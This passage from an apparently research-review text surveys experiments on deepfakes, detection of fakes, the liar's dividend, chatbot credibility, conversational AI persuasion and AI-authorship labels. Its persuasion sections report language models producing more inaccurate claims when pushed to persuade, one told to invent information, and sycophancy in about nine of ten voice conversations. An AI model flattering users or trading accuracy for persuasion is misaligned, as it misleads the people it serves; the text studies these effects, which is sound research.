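Video's advantage appears most often when the footage is genuine, even if the story told about it is false. The videos in the Indian experiment and the Ukraine video showed real people and places. Someone who checks such a clip for signs of fakery may find none, because the false part is the description. The Warren deepfake and the AI images had to pass as real before they could support a story. This explanation doesn't fit every result, since Dan's fake videos outperformed text and the real footage about MH370 did not.

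The two claims in Hameleers and van der Meer's experiment also differed in whether anyone would expect a video of them. Cameras follow Putin and Zelensky constantly, so footage of a meeting is plausible. MH370 vanished at night, far from any likely witness, so a viewer might wonder who could have filmed a missile hitting it. Rini limited the argument about recordings to public events for a similar reason. But Hameleers and van der Meer did not vary this separately. Opinion about Ukraine was also more polarised, which could have made people readier to accept evidence that suited their views.

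An event's plausibility can matter far more than its medium. In a second experiment, Barari and colleagues asked the same respondents to pick out deepfakes from eight news videos. Only 21% spotted a fake in which Hillary Clinton made an unremarkable point about an opponent's tax plan, while 89% spotted one in which Donald Trump announced his resignation before the election. That 68-percentage-point gap is far larger than any difference between media in these experiments. The result supports Sorell's doubts about political deepfakes, because the fakes that would do the most damage if people believed them tend to be the easiest to disbelieve.

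Some of the disagreement comes from what researchers measured. Murphy and colleagues and Wittenberg and colleagues both found a clearer advantage for video when they measured what people thought had happened than when they measured opinions. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) reports that deepfakes reduced support for politicians even among viewers who suspected a fake. But the choice of measure cannot explain the Warren result, because Barari and colleagues asked about both belief and feelings and found no reliable advantage for video on either.

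The experiments suggest that video somewhat increases belief in an event when the footage looks real and a camera might have caught the event. The evidence for audio alone is weaker. Audio did no better than text in the Indian or Warren experiments, but it had an advantage in Murphy and colleagues' memory test and in the fact-checks that people received as voice messages.

### Telling real recordings from fakes

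In five preregistered experiments with 2,215 recruited participants, Groh and colleagues found that people detected fabricated speeches more easily on video than in transcripts. This suggests that people don't trust video simply because it looks lifelike.

In the first experiment, 501 people judged 32 speeches by Donald Trump and Joe Biden, knowing that half were fabricated. They were right about 57% of the transcripts, 64% of the silent videos, 81% of the audio clips and 86% of the videos with sound. Guessing would have given 50%, so the words alone helped very little. People relied mostly on how the speaker looked and sounded.

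Those fakes used an actor's voice. In 2023, Groh and colleagues improved the pictures and also made versions with text-to-speech software trained on the presidents' voices. When 302 people watched both kinds, they identified 83% of the fakes with an actor's voice and 72% of those with a synthetic one. Another 1,006 people judged real speeches and fakes with synthetic voices, without knowing how many were fake. Their accuracy was 58% for transcripts, 65% for audio and 74% for video with sound. Audio's lead over transcripts had shrunk from 24 percentage points to 7, probably in large part because the cloned voices gave listeners fewer clues than the actor's voice had.

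Groh and colleagues can rule out that people were more accurate simply because they became more suspicious, which would raise accuracy if most of the speeches were fake. Some participants saw a set in which only a fifth of the speeches were fake. In that group, video with sound raised accuracy by 11.7 points on real speeches and by 27.2 points on fakes, compared with transcripts, so discernment improved by about 39 points.

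All these participants knew they were looking for fakes. In the fifth experiment, Groh and colleagues showed 200 people the same kinds of speeches and asked only what came to mind. They then counted the answers that expressed suspicion:

| Format | Fabricated speeches suspected | Real speeches suspected |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 7.3% | 4.8% |
| Audio | 13.0% | 8.6% |
| Video with sound | 32.4% | 6.0% |

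Video still helped people tell real from fake, but about two thirds of responses to the fake videos expressed no suspicion. Some of those people may have had doubts they did not write down. Even so, detection fell from roughly 70% when people were asked about fakes to 32% when they were not, which shows how much the question itself prompts people to look for them. Suspicion of synthetic audio was only about four points higher than suspicion of real audio. In a family chat, few people would be likely to question Ana's clip because of the voice alone.

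People in *As Good as a Coin Toss* (Cooke, Edwards and colleagues, 2024) did much worse, even though they were asked directly. The 1,276 participants classified images, audio and video in surveys that resembled a social media feed. Their average accuracy was 51.2%, ranging from 49.4% for images to 54.5% for video with sound, with audio at 53.7%. They judged 64.6% of authentic items and 61.2% of items with synthetic content to be authentic, a difference of only 3.4 points.

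The choice of material may explain much of the difference between the two studies. Groh and colleagues used two of the most familiar faces and voices in the United States and one style of video, a speaker facing the camera. Cooke and colleagues used a wider range of subjects, including animals, landscapes and people speaking foreign languages. Participants did slightly worse when they did not know the language, and older people did worse than younger ones, especially with sound. Those who said they knew a lot about synthetic media did no better than others. None of them could check a source or read comments, as they might online, so the results measure only what people can do by looking and listening.

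Sound helped people tell real recordings from fakes in both studies. Cooke and colleagues showed the same 30 videos with and without sound, and accuracy was 55.9% with it and 50.7% without. This advantage is too small to offer much protection in practice, but like Groh and colleagues' results, it suggests that a fuller recording doesn't always make a fake more believable.

### Visible flaws and the age of the fakes

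Extra sound and pictures can help viewers spot a fake because it can then have more flaws. In *Is Seeing Believing?*, Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues (2026) studied how such flaws affect credibility. They filmed an unknown presenter giving a short lesson about viruses. In September 2023, they showed 365 Americans either the original or a version with a synthetic face, a synthetic voice or both. Credibility averaged 6.18 out of 7 for the original and 5.64 when both were synthetic. Replacing only the face or only the voice did not lower it detectably.

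The share of viewers who thought someone had digitally altered the video rose from 14% for the original to 32% with the synthetic voice, 42% with the synthetic face and 54% with both. People who suspected an alteration tended to find the message less credible, whether or not they were right. But a score of 5.64 is still high, and viewers of the fake learned as much from the lesson as everyone else. The lesson was accurate, so the flaws made people slightly less willing to believe true information.

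Flaws can also lower a video's credibility when no AI is involved. In another experiment, Wegmann and colleagues laid a moving ghost image over the genuine video, and its credibility dropped from 6.2 to 5.8. In a different experiment, a fainter ghost image produced no detectable drop from the original. The researchers had expected flaws to reduce credibility by making a video harder to follow, but people found the deepfakes as easy to process as the real recording. Suspicion is a more likely explanation, although the experiments did not establish it as the cause.

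Real video can make a fake voice harder to detect. When Groh and colleagues played an actor's imitation of the presidents on its own, listeners recognised it as an actor about 85% of the time, but this fell to about 75% when the audio accompanied real footage of the presidents giving the same speeches. Real audio also seems to make fake video harder to detect. In Cooke and colleagues' surveys, people correctly classified 43.4% of clips that combined synthetic video with authentic audio, compared with 49% of clips in which both were synthetic. These results fit the realism heuristic better than the overall detection scores do, because people were more willing to accept the rest of a recording when part of it was convincing.

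The fakes in these experiments are old by the standards of the technology:

| Study | Age of the fakes | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Barari and colleagues | 2020 | Deepfake video deceived about as many people as audio or text |
| Groh and colleagues, updated set | 2023 | 74% accuracy for video with sound, 58% for transcripts |
| Wegmann and colleagues | 2023 | Credibility fell when both face and voice were synthetic |
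| Hameleers and van der Meer | 2023 | AI images rarely did better than text |
| Cooke and colleagues | 2024 or earlier | 51.2% accuracy across all media |
| Murphy and colleagues | 2025 or earlier | More false memories than text, but no consistent advantage in persuasion |

Cooke and colleagues warned that people might already be worse at detecting fakes than they had measured, because generators were improving so quickly. Fakes made in 2026 are likely to have fewer visible flaws than any of those tested, so the detection rates in the table are probably too high for current fakes. In KSL's *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media*, Kaye Banner, a student researcher at Utah Valley University, describes an experiment in which deepfake videos scored at least as high for credibility as their real counterparts.

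A perfect deepfake would not necessarily be very persuasive, because viewers would presumably respond to it as they do to genuine footage. If Wittenberg and colleagues' results carry over, viewers would be about a quarter of an SD more confident that the event happened than readers of a transcript, but would agree with the message only about a tenth of an SD more. The deepfake could still do a lot of harm when the event itself is damaging, as in a fabricated scandal, because the forger only needs people to believe that it happened.

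### Doubting genuine recordings

Fakes can also leave people unsure what to believe. Wegmann and colleagues compare the uncertainty they found with that in an earlier British experiment, which used a 2018 deepfake of Barack Obama insulting Donald Trump. The comedian Jordan Peele voiced Obama and appeared at the end of the original video to reveal that it was fake. Researchers showed 2,005 people either the full video or one of two shorter versions without the ending, then asked whether Obama had ever used the insult.

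About 15% of those who saw the shorter versions said yes, and about 36% said they did not know. Among those who saw the full video, 17% said yes and 27.5% did not know, so the ending reduced uncertainty but not deception. Some of the uncertainty may have come from the word "ever", since nobody could be sure what Obama had said in private, but this would have affected all the groups. People who were unsure also trusted news on social media less, but the researchers estimated that the deepfake, by increasing uncertainty, lowered trust by only about 0.015 points on a four-point scale. The experiment had no text version, so it cannot show whether video creates more uncertainty than a written rumour.

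People doubt genuine videos too, especially when the content is politically unwelcome. Barari and colleagues included a real recording of Obama caught on a microphone suggesting to Russia's president that he would have more room to negotiate after an election. Half of Republicans believed it was authentic, compared with 20% of Democrats. When the clip showed Trump urging Americans to take precautions against Covid-19, 81% of Republicans and 58% of Democrats believed it was authentic. These results partly support Rini's forecast that the public would divide by party over recordings. But respondents knew that some of the clips were fake, which may have given them a reason to reject what they disliked.

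Politicians can exploit such doubts by calling a true report fake. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this benefit the "liar's dividend". In *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes, this election* (2024), Schiff, Schiff and Bueno summarise five studies of it that they ran with more than 15,000 Americans between 2020 and 2022. Participants read a text report or watched a video of a real scandal, such as a politician's offensive remarks about race or gender. Some then read a statement in which the politician called the story false and said that nobody could know what was true with so much misinformation around.

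In one study, 44% of people who read about a politician's scandal said they would not support the politician. After a false denial, that share fell to between 32% and 34%, and even members of the opposing party became more favourable. When the scandal was on video, Schiff and colleagues found no benefit from false denials in most cases. This difference would make sense if people treat recordings as evidence and written reports as testimony. However, their latest study showed signs that false claims about video might work better as people became more aware of deepfakes.

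Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, found that falsely calling a real video a deepfake could help the politician shown in it. In early 2024, they showed 182 people in a German-language sample a real clip of one of two American state politicians slurring a speech, along with a claim that the politician was drunk. Participants then read either an apology or a false statement that the clip was a deepfake. Those who read the false statement rated the politician's leadership about 1.2 points higher on a seven-point scale than those who read the apology, and were also more likely to think the video had been manipulated.

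Grohmann and colleagues compared the denial with an apology, while Schiff and colleagues' video experiments compared it with silence, so the two studies contradict each other less than they seem to. An apology confirms the accusation, so a denial could look better even if few people believed it. An exploratory analysis supports this explanation, since only 0.20 points of the denial's 1.22-point advantage in leadership ratings came through a stronger belief that the video was fake.

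Still, participants were more willing to doubt the footage than Schiff and colleagues' results would suggest. On a scale from 1 ("not technically manipulated") through 4 ("undecided") to 7 ("technically manipulated"), people who had just read a politician's apology for one of the genuine clips gave that clip an average rating of 4.09. Most participants were students, and they were unlikely to know the politicians or their usual way of speaking. By contrast, respondents in Schiff and colleagues' studies were somewhat familiar with half of the videos, which may have made those videos harder to deny.

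## Whether a conversation is believed more than a page

Chatbots mostly answer in text, without audio or video. Experiments find that their conversational format can still make people more likely to accept false claims, but has little effect on whether they accept true ones. Live conversations with a chatbot also change opinions more than a short written message does. It is much less certain whether speech adds to this effect, because few researchers have compared spoken and typed versions of the same conversation.

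### The same answers as a page, a chat and a voice

In June 2023, Anderl and colleagues gave 556 people in the UK questions and answers on six general-knowledge topics, such as how many people died on the Titanic and what appendicitis is. One group read the answers on what looked like Wikipedia pages. Another watched screen recordings of ChatGPT typing them out, and a third watched videos of an Alexa smart speaker reading them aloud. The wording was the same in every format.

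Half of the answers each person received contained two to four errors. Some errors were factual, but others were contradictions that people could spot without knowing the subject. For example, a faulty answer about meeting a wolf correctly recommended making loud noises, but the reason it gave was to keep the wolf from noticing. In October 2023, the researchers repeated the experiment with another 666 people and four of the six topics.

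In both experiments, people found answers from the voice assistant more credible than answers from the encyclopedia. They also rated the text chatbot as more credible than the encyclopedia. The chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations below the voice assistant in the first experiment, but the two did not reliably differ in the second. Format accounted for about 11% of the variation in ratings not explained by other factors in the first experiment, and 3% in the second. People still noticed mistakes, rating accurate answers higher overall.

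They noticed fewer mistakes in some formats than in others, however. These were the differences in discernment:

| Comparison | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Voice assistant and encyclopedia | Worse with the voice assistant | Worse with the voice assistant |
| Typing chatbot and encyclopedia | No detectable difference | Worse with the chatbot |
| Voice assistant and typing chatbot | Worse with the voice assistant | No detectable difference |

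The evidence that a voice assistant weakens discernment is stronger than the evidence that a text chatbot does. If a text chatbot had no effect on discernment, a gap as large as the one in the second experiment would still appear by chance about 3% of the time.

The change of topics probably didn't create the gap between the chatbot and the encyclopedia. One of the two topics that Anderl and colleagues dropped was the number of bones in the human body. In the first experiment, people who got this answer from the chatbot or the voice assistant rated the faulty version slightly higher than the accurate one. Dropping the topic should have helped users of both formats tell accurate answers from faulty ones, yet chatbot users still did this less well than encyclopedia readers.

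Anderl and colleagues suggest that reading helps people find errors, because they can go back over a sentence, and that conversation separately makes them less critical. An encyclopedia involves only reading, a voice assistant only conversation, and a text chatbot both. This would explain why the chatbot tended to fall between the other two.

### Brand names and general trust

Removing the ChatGPT branding in the second experiment made no detectable difference to the ratings or to the effect of the format. The branding could have made the answers more credible because ChatGPT is famous, or less credible because it is known for inventing facts.

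The result counts against an explanation based on ChatGPT's reputation, but not against the machine heuristic, because people who saw the unbranded version could still tell it was a chatbot.

In both experiments, participants' general trust was highest for online encyclopedias, but their ratings of particular answers contradicted this. The ratings support the view that people treat chatbots as authorities, though a survey of attitudes would have suggested that they treat AI claims as hearsay.

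Each participant saw only one format, so the preference appears only when the groups are compared, and it does not mean that anyone knowingly preferred a chatbot's answer to an encyclopedia's. Someone like Ana could honestly say that she trusts Wikipedia more than ChatGPT and never notice that she had judged ChatGPT's answer less strictly. Her general doubts would protect her only if she remembered to apply them to the answer she was reading.

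### What might make conversation credible

Anderl and colleagues also asked about four experiences that might explain the effect: social presence, processing fluency (how easy the information was to understand), enjoyment and mental effort. Here are the average scores out of 7 for three of them, with the first experiment's score before the second's:

| Experience | Encyclopedia | Typing chatbot | Voice assistant |
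|---|---|---|---|
| Social presence | 2.49, 2.56 | 3.72, 3.53 | 3.41, 3.26 |
| Processing fluency | 5.97, 5.90 | 5.95, 5.77 | 5.61, 5.45 |
| Enjoyment | 5.24, 4.53 | 4.96, 4.99 | 4.60, 4.32 |

People tended to find the answers more credible when they felt more social presence, found the answers easier to follow, or enjoyed them more. The chatbot and voice assistant both created more social presence than the encyclopedia, which fits the idea that people apply the habits of human conversation to them. The voice assistant was at least as credible as the chatbot, even though it was harder to follow and less enjoyable, which should have made it less credible.

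These experiences explain little of why people believed the two conversational formats more than the encyclopedia. The difference stayed about the same size when the researchers controlled for them, possibly because their positive and negative influences cancelled out. People reported similar mental effort across formats, so there is no sign that they believed the voice assistant because they were trying less hard, although they may have misjudged their effort.

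The associations also don't show what caused what. Participants reported their experiences once, after rating all the answers, and someone who already believed an answer may have remembered it as easier to follow. To test the effect of social presence, researchers would have to vary it deliberately, for example by making the voice sound more mechanical.

Participants in these experiments did not have conversations themselves, which is a more basic limitation. They watched or heard what appeared to be someone else's exchange, on topics they had not chosen, and could not ask questions. Anderl and colleagues expect real conversations to have a stronger effect because they would feel more social. That is plausible, but real users can also challenge an answer or ask where it came from, which might make errors easier to find.

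### False health claims in a chat and on a forum

In the Polish experiment by Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero, the chat format again favoured false information. The researchers also included a discussion forum, which allowed them to check whether the effect was specific to AI. Average credibility on their 5-point scale was as follows:

| Format | True claims | False claims | Discernment | All claims |
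|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online article | 3.17 | 2.17 | 1.00 | 2.67 |
| ChatGPT conversation | 3.09 | 2.56 | 0.53 | 2.82 |
| Forum post | 3.20 | 2.83 | 0.37 | 3.02 |

The false claims were that drinking one's own urine is good for health and that 80% of people with high blood pressure need no medication. Participants found them about 0.45 SD more credible in a ChatGPT conversation than in an article, and about 0.75 SD more credible on the forum than in an article. Both differences are larger than the roughly 0.25 SD advantage of video over transcripts in Wittenberg and colleagues' experiments, although those measured belief in an event, not the credibility of a claim.

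False claims scored below 3, the midpoint of the scale, in every format, so the averages do not show that most readers believed them. Readers of the article mostly rejected the false claims, while readers of the forum post were close to undecided. True claims scored only slightly above the midpoint, which suggests that people were cautious about all the material. Even so, a person with high blood pressure who is undecided about medication could come to harm by putting off treatment.

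The forum had the highest average credibility overall, which counts against the hearsay view. A forum post is a second-hand claim from a stranger that no editor has checked, so if people discounted claims according to their origin, they should have discounted the forum most heavily. Its overall lead over the chatbot could have been due to chance, but its lead over the article probably was not. People also rated the false claims 0.28 points more credible on the forum than in the chatbot's reply.

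Readers may have thought the forum post's advice came from a doctor because the username sounded like an expert's, which would partly defend the hearsay view. But they had no way to check who the poster was, and a reader who treats unverified claims as hearsay should not give much weight to a username. Repeating the experiment with an ordinary username would show how much this mattered. It would also help show whether the chatbot scored lower for false claims because readers mildly distrust AI or because the forum poster seemed to be an expert.

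No group read the claims as plain text, so it is also unclear whether the chat and forum formats raised belief in false claims or the article format lowered it. Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero suggest that an article may encourage people to think more carefully. The ratings are consistent with this, since careful readers would rate only the false claims lower, whereas readers who distrusted articles in general would rate true claims lower too.

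People who often used language models were apparently neither more trusting nor more careful than others. Among the 146 people who saw the ChatGPT conversations, how often they used language models had almost no correlation with how credible they found the texts (r = 0.01). The study could have missed a weak relationship, but not a strong one.

The sample was not typical of the public. Most recruits were students earning course credit, and the others came through social media. Women made up 80% of the final group, and the average age was under 29. Everyone read in Polish and gave each text a single rating. Because there were only two false claims, a peculiarity of either one could have strongly influenced the results. There is also only limited evidence for one of the true claims, that soaking the feet in warm water helps to reduce a fever.

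### An experiment in which the format made no difference

*Do You Trust ChatGPT?* (Huschens, Briesch and colleagues, 2023) found that people gave texts similar credibility ratings whether they appeared in a ChatGPT window, on a Wikipedia page or in a plain layout. The 606 English-speaking participants each read four short texts, on the Academy Awards, Canada, malware and the US Senate. Two came from Wikipedia, and ChatGPT wrote the other two.

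Anderl and colleagues think the chatbot had no advantage here because it was less obviously conversational. Huschens and colleagues showed still images, so nobody watched the answer appear word by word. But Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero also used still images, and their chatbot did have an advantage when its claims were false.

The accuracy of the texts is a better explanation. Huschens and colleagues checked ChatGPT's texts and found no major errors, so their participants had almost nothing false to judge. In the Polish experiment, too, the format made no detectable difference to how much people believed true claims. The two results agree if the chat format mainly makes people doubt false claims less. If so, the format would make a chatbot's reply recommending vinegar for strep throat more believable, but not a reply saying that strep throat needs antibiotics.

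Huschens and colleagues also put text from both ChatGPT and Wikipedia into all three layouts, which let them separate the effect of format from the effect of style. People found ChatGPT's writing clearer and more engaging than Wikipedia's, but not more competent or trustworthy. Real chatbots have both the format and the style, so experiments that used identical wording could underestimate how credible people find chatbots' answers in everyday use.

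### Conversations that change opinions

Having people talk with a model themselves is more informative than having them rate someone else's exchange. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had tens of thousands of British adults discuss political issues with language models instructed to argue for a particular position. Each person rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers measured persuasion by comparing the final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

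Instead of talking with the AI, some participants read a 200-word persuasive message it had written. Conversation was 41% more persuasive than the message with OpenAI's GPT-4o (a difference of 2.94 points) and 52% more persuasive with GPT-4.5 (3.60 points). Dividing each difference by its percentage shows that the message alone moved opinion by about 7.2 points with GPT-4o and 6.9 points with GPT-4.5.

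| Model | Written message | Conversation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 7.2 points | about 10.1 points | 2.94 points |
| GPT-4.5 | about 6.9 points | about 10.5 points | 3.60 points |

The written message therefore had roughly two thirds of the effect of the conversation. An increase of 41% or 52% amounts to only three or four points on a 100-point scale, though that could still matter in a close vote if many people had such conversations.

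Length may explain part of the difference, because the conversations lasted nine minutes on average, while most people could read 200 words in about one minute. To separate the effect of length from that of dialogue, researchers could give one group an essay as long as a conversation and another group the transcript of someone else's conversation. If the live conversation still persuaded more people than the transcript, the likely reason would be that the AI responded to each person individually.

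Hackenburg and colleagues found that giving models information about the person they were talking to, such as their age, politics and reasons for their opinion, made the models only 0.43 points more persuasive on average. Sundar's comparison of ChatGPT to a butler suggests that people believe an answer because it seems to fit them, but the fit evidently does not depend much on personal information. A model can also fit its answer to someone by addressing the objection they have just typed, which all of the conversations allowed.

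The effect also varies widely between people. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, asked Americans for their opinion after every message from an AI persuader. About half barely changed their minds. The rest shifted substantially early in the conversation, then moved partly back toward their original opinions. If British participants reacted the same way, an average shift of ten points would describe few of them well, and the later minutes of a long conversation might add little.

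In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, between 36% and 42% of the GPT-4o conversations' effect on opinion remained a month later. Participants stayed for seven turns on average when two would have earned them their fee, but they had volunteered for a paid study. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to spend as long arguing about policy with a chatbot in ordinary life.

### Many claims, some of them false

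The most successful way to persuade people was to give them a lot of information. Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned the models one of eight strategies, including telling stories, appealing to the person's moral values and presenting facts and evidence. Models told to focus on facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 points for models told only to be as persuasive as possible.

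The researchers then counted the claims that a fact-checker could verify. Across the strategies, each additional claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. The number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect between all the conditions they tested.

If the figure of 0.30 points per claim also applied to the comparison with a written message, a conversation would need 10 to 12 more claims than the message to account for its advantage. The average conversation contained only 5.6 claims, which suggests that extra information explains only part of the advantage. This is a rough check, because GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 may have made more claims than average and the relationship between claims and persuasion is a correlation.

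The extra information was often less accurate. Overall, 81% of the models' claims were more accurate than inaccurate, according to an AI fact-checker whose scores agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. For a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, the share was 62% when the model was instructed to use facts and evidence and 78% under other instructions. For GPT-4.5, the same instruction lowered the share from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.

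Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated that a system combining all the most persuasive options would move opinion by 15.9 points and make about 22 claims per conversation, nearly 30% of them inaccurate. The average across all the conditions they tested was 9.4 points, with 16% of claims inaccurate.

False claims do not appear to have made the models more persuasive. In one condition, the researchers told a model to invent information, and it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Across all conditions, when the researchers controlled for the total number of claims, the number of inaccurate ones had no detectable effect on persuasion. A model pushed to produce many facts probably makes more mistakes, and people are persuaded by the number of claims without noticing the mistakes.

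In Anderl and colleagues' experiments, the format made people worse at noticing errors in a fixed text. A persuasive conversation poses a different problem, because the text itself can become less accurate as the AI tries harder to convince. A user may face both problems at once, although Hackenburg and colleagues measured opinions, not whether people could tell true claims from false ones.

### Speaking and typing

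Anderl and colleagues came close to isolating the effect of a voice by having a voice assistant and a text chatbot give the same answers. The voice was reliably more credible in only one of their two experiments, and that difference may have been because listeners couldn't reread the answers. The experiments measured credibility, so they cannot show whether speech is more persuasive.

Most tests of spoken persuasion lack a suitable typed comparison. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4o, a safety report published in 2024, describes an experiment on political opinions with more than 3,800 Americans. The AI's audio clips had 78% of the effect of human clips, and its spoken conversations had 65% of the effect of human conversations. This suggests that the AI's voice was not unusually persuasive in 2024. But because the experiment compared AI speech only with human speech, it doesn't show whether the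 same AI would have been more or less persuasive in writing.

Moore and colleagues studied both spoken and typed conversations. In the spoken group, 24 people talked with OpenAI's GPT-5 about propositions such as "Social media are making people stupid". Their opinions moved further towards the AI's side than those of a control group of nine, who talked with it about something unrelated. The opinions of 32 people who typed also moved further than the control group's. The researchers did not test the spoken and typed groups against each other.

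With 24 people in one group and 32 in the other, such a test would have had a good chance of detecting a difference only if it was about three quarters of an SD or more. That is about three times as large as video's advantage over transcripts in making people believe an event happened. The people in the spoken group also saw a transcript on screen, so the study shows that AI can persuade people in a spoken conversation but does not isolate the effect of the voice.

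Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *The AI's Poker Face*, ran a much larger experiment with 616 people in the UK. Most of them spent about ten minutes talking aloud with GPT-4o about feminism. Before and after, they placed themselves on a scale from 0 (feminism had not gone far enough) to 10 (it had gone too far). The researchers told the AI to maintain one of these two positions or gave it no position. A control group recorded their own views without talking to the AI, to test whether putting an opinion into words is enough to change it.

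Compared with the control group, people moved 0.96 points towards "not far enough" when the AI took that side, and 0.38 points towards "too far" when it took the opposite side. Even when the AI had no assigned position, they moved 0.37 points towards "not far enough". The researchers had not told the AI to persuade anyone in any of these conditions, so an everyday conversation could shift someone's opinion without a user or a company intending it.

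Everyone who talked to the AI did so by voice, so this experiment does not isolate the effect of voice either. The larger shift would be 9.6 points on a 100-point scale, close to the 10.1 points for typed conversations with GPT-4o in Hackenburg and colleagues' study. The topics, instructions and model versions all differed, so the similar figures do not show that speech and typing are equally persuasive. Frantzi and colleagues conclude only that the persuasive effects found in typed conversations also occur in spoken ones. None of these experiments gave the AI a face, so they do not test Gulati and Oliver's suggestion that people trust a chatbot more when they cannot see a face.

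The transcripts do offer evidence about another of Gulati and Oliver's suggestions, that people become less critical when a chatbot seems to empathise. Frantzi and colleagues used a second AI model to look for sycophancy, meaning that the chatbot supported the user's opinion and avoided any real challenge to it. They found it in about nine out of ten conversations. People whose conversations contained it enjoyed them more and thought the AI was more persuasive, but their opinions changed no more than other people's.

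The comparison is weak because so few conversations were free of sycophancy and the researchers did not assign people to a more or less agreeable AI. But comparing the assigned positions also showed that people's impressions were a poor guide to how much their opinions changed. Participants found the AI about equally persuasive whichever side it took, even though it moved them two and a half times as far in one direction as in the other. Users' answers about whether a chatbot influenced them may therefore reflect how pleasant it was more than how it affected their opinions.

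## Whether saying that AI made a claim lowers belief in it

On average, people believe a text slightly less once they learn that AI wrote it, as we would expect if they treat AI claims as hearsay. A 2026 meta-analysis by Kim, Lee and Park combined 41 results from 31 studies of news. People rated both the message and its source as slightly less credible when a label named AI as the author than when it named a human.

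Kim and colleagues also examined why the penalty varied between studies. It was larger when a human had actually written the whole article. Researchers often put an AI label on a journalist's work to keep the wording the same in both conditions, so those experiments probably overstate the penalty for accurately labeling an article that AI wrote. The penalty did not reliably depend on whether the topic involved people's values or on how participants thought about sources.

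### What readers think the label means

*People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two experiments. In the first, 1,976 Americans saw 16 news headlines laid out like Facebook posts, half of which were true. Each story had two versions, one from a news outlet or fact-checking site and one that ChatGPT had written from the full article. Some participants saw no labels, and others saw "Generated by Artificial Intelligence" on some or all of the ChatGPT headlines. One group also saw the label on headlines written by humans. Half of the participants rated how accurate the headlines were, and the rest said how likely they would be to share them.

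Labeling headlines as AI-generated lowered their ratings by 2.66 percentage points on average. The drop was similar for true and false headlines, and for headlines written by humans and by ChatGPT. In another group, labeling every false headline as false lowered ratings by 9.33 points, so participants evidently did not take "AI-generated" to mean "false".

The AI label affected belief in true and false headlines alike, so readers could tell them apart about as well as without it. A "false" label helps readers tell them apart better, but someone has to check each claim before labeling it.

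When there were no labels, people rated ChatGPT's headlines 0.23 points more accurate than the human versions on a six-point scale. Labelling all of ChatGPT's headlines lowered their ratings by 0.17 points, averaged over accuracy and sharing, which roughly cancelled the advantage from ChatGPT's wording.

The second experiment tested why the label lowers belief, using about 3,000 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants first read one of three definitions of "AI-generated": that AI had only made the text clearer and adapted its style, that AI had written a first draft, or that AI had chosen the topic and written the whole article. The label lowered ratings among people who read the third definition and among those who read none. It had no detectable effect on the other two groups.

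Altay and Gilardi conclude that readers who see an unexplained label assume full automation, with no human supervision. The results fit that conclusion, although the milder definitions may also have reassured people who had made no particular assumption. Wording also mattered in *Are all uses of AI created equal?* (2026), by Patrick Merle, Mitch Krueger and Erika Schneider. According to *New Research on the Effects of AI Disclosure*, a Florida State University news item, they found that people considered messages less credible with the label "AI-generated" than with "AI-assisted" or "AI-influenced".

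An AI label may also lower trust in the publisher more than trust in the article. Toff and Simon (2023), in *Or they could just not use it?*, showed 1,483 Americans one of three AI-written articles, about the film *Barbie*, a BRICS summit or the criminal investigation of Hunter Biden. The byline named an invented outlet, Intelligent Press. On a scale from 0 to 10, average trust in the outlet was 5.9 without an AI label and 5.5 with one, a drop of about 0.17 SD. Ratings of the article's accuracy and fairness barely changed.

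Toff and Simon did not detect a fall in perceived accuracy, which seems to contradict the headline experiments. The difference may come from sample size. Altay and Gilardi could detect a much smaller effect because they collected more than 90,000 ratings, while each of Toff and Simon's participants rated one article. Toff and Simon's figures do not rule out a fall as small as the one for headlines. Readers may also depend less on the label when they see a full article, because it gives them more to judge than a headline does.

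The penalty was largest among people who trusted the news and knew how journalists work. Among those who already distrusted the news, the label neither lowered nor raised trust in the outlet. Toff and Simon had thought that these people might prefer a machine to a journalist they suspected of bias, which would have fitted the machine heuristic.

Some articles ended with a list of the news reports that the AI system had drawn on. On these articles, the AI label no longer lowered trust in the outlet by much. The list had no reliable effect on trust overall, so it seems to have helped mainly by offsetting the effect of the label. This supports the hearsay view. If Ana's article about vinegar carried an AI label and a list of medical sources, she might trust it about as much as an unlabelled article, whether or not the sources supported the claim.

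More than 80% of participants wanted news organisations to disclose their use of AI. An outlet that does so can expect to lose a little of their trust, which gives it a reason not to disclose.

### An experiment in which the label helped false claims

An experiment on health posts in China produced a very different result. In spring 2024, 433 people read eight posts in the style of Weibo, a platform similar to X. GPT-4 had written four accurate posts from articles that debunked health rumours, and four misleading ones from the rumours themselves. Each post was randomly shown with or without a red notice above it that read "Attention: The content was detected as being generated by AI".

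The notice lowered the credibility of the accurate posts by 0.21 points on a five-point scale, and the published estimates imply that it raised the credibility of the misleading posts by about 0.71 points. Without the notice, people rated accurate posts 0.84 points higher than misleading ones. With it, they rated the misleading posts very slightly higher, so on average they could no longer tell the two apart.

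AI labels would do harm if they always had this effect, but the experiment included only four misleading posts, two about food safety and two about preventing disease. Among people with average attitudes to AI, the notice raised the credibility of the food posts by 1.05 points. Since the overall average increase was 0.71, the increase for the disease posts must have been about 0.4. Most of the effect therefore came from the two food posts, and something peculiar to either of them could have produced much of it.

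The 433 participants make the estimate precise for these eight posts, but provide little evidence about how the notice would affect other posts. The researchers checked whether differences between the posts explained the result and found no sign that they did. However, the check appears to have accounted only for some posts being more believable than others, not for the notice having a stronger effect on some than on others. The researchers acknowledge that a test with so few posts could miss real differences.

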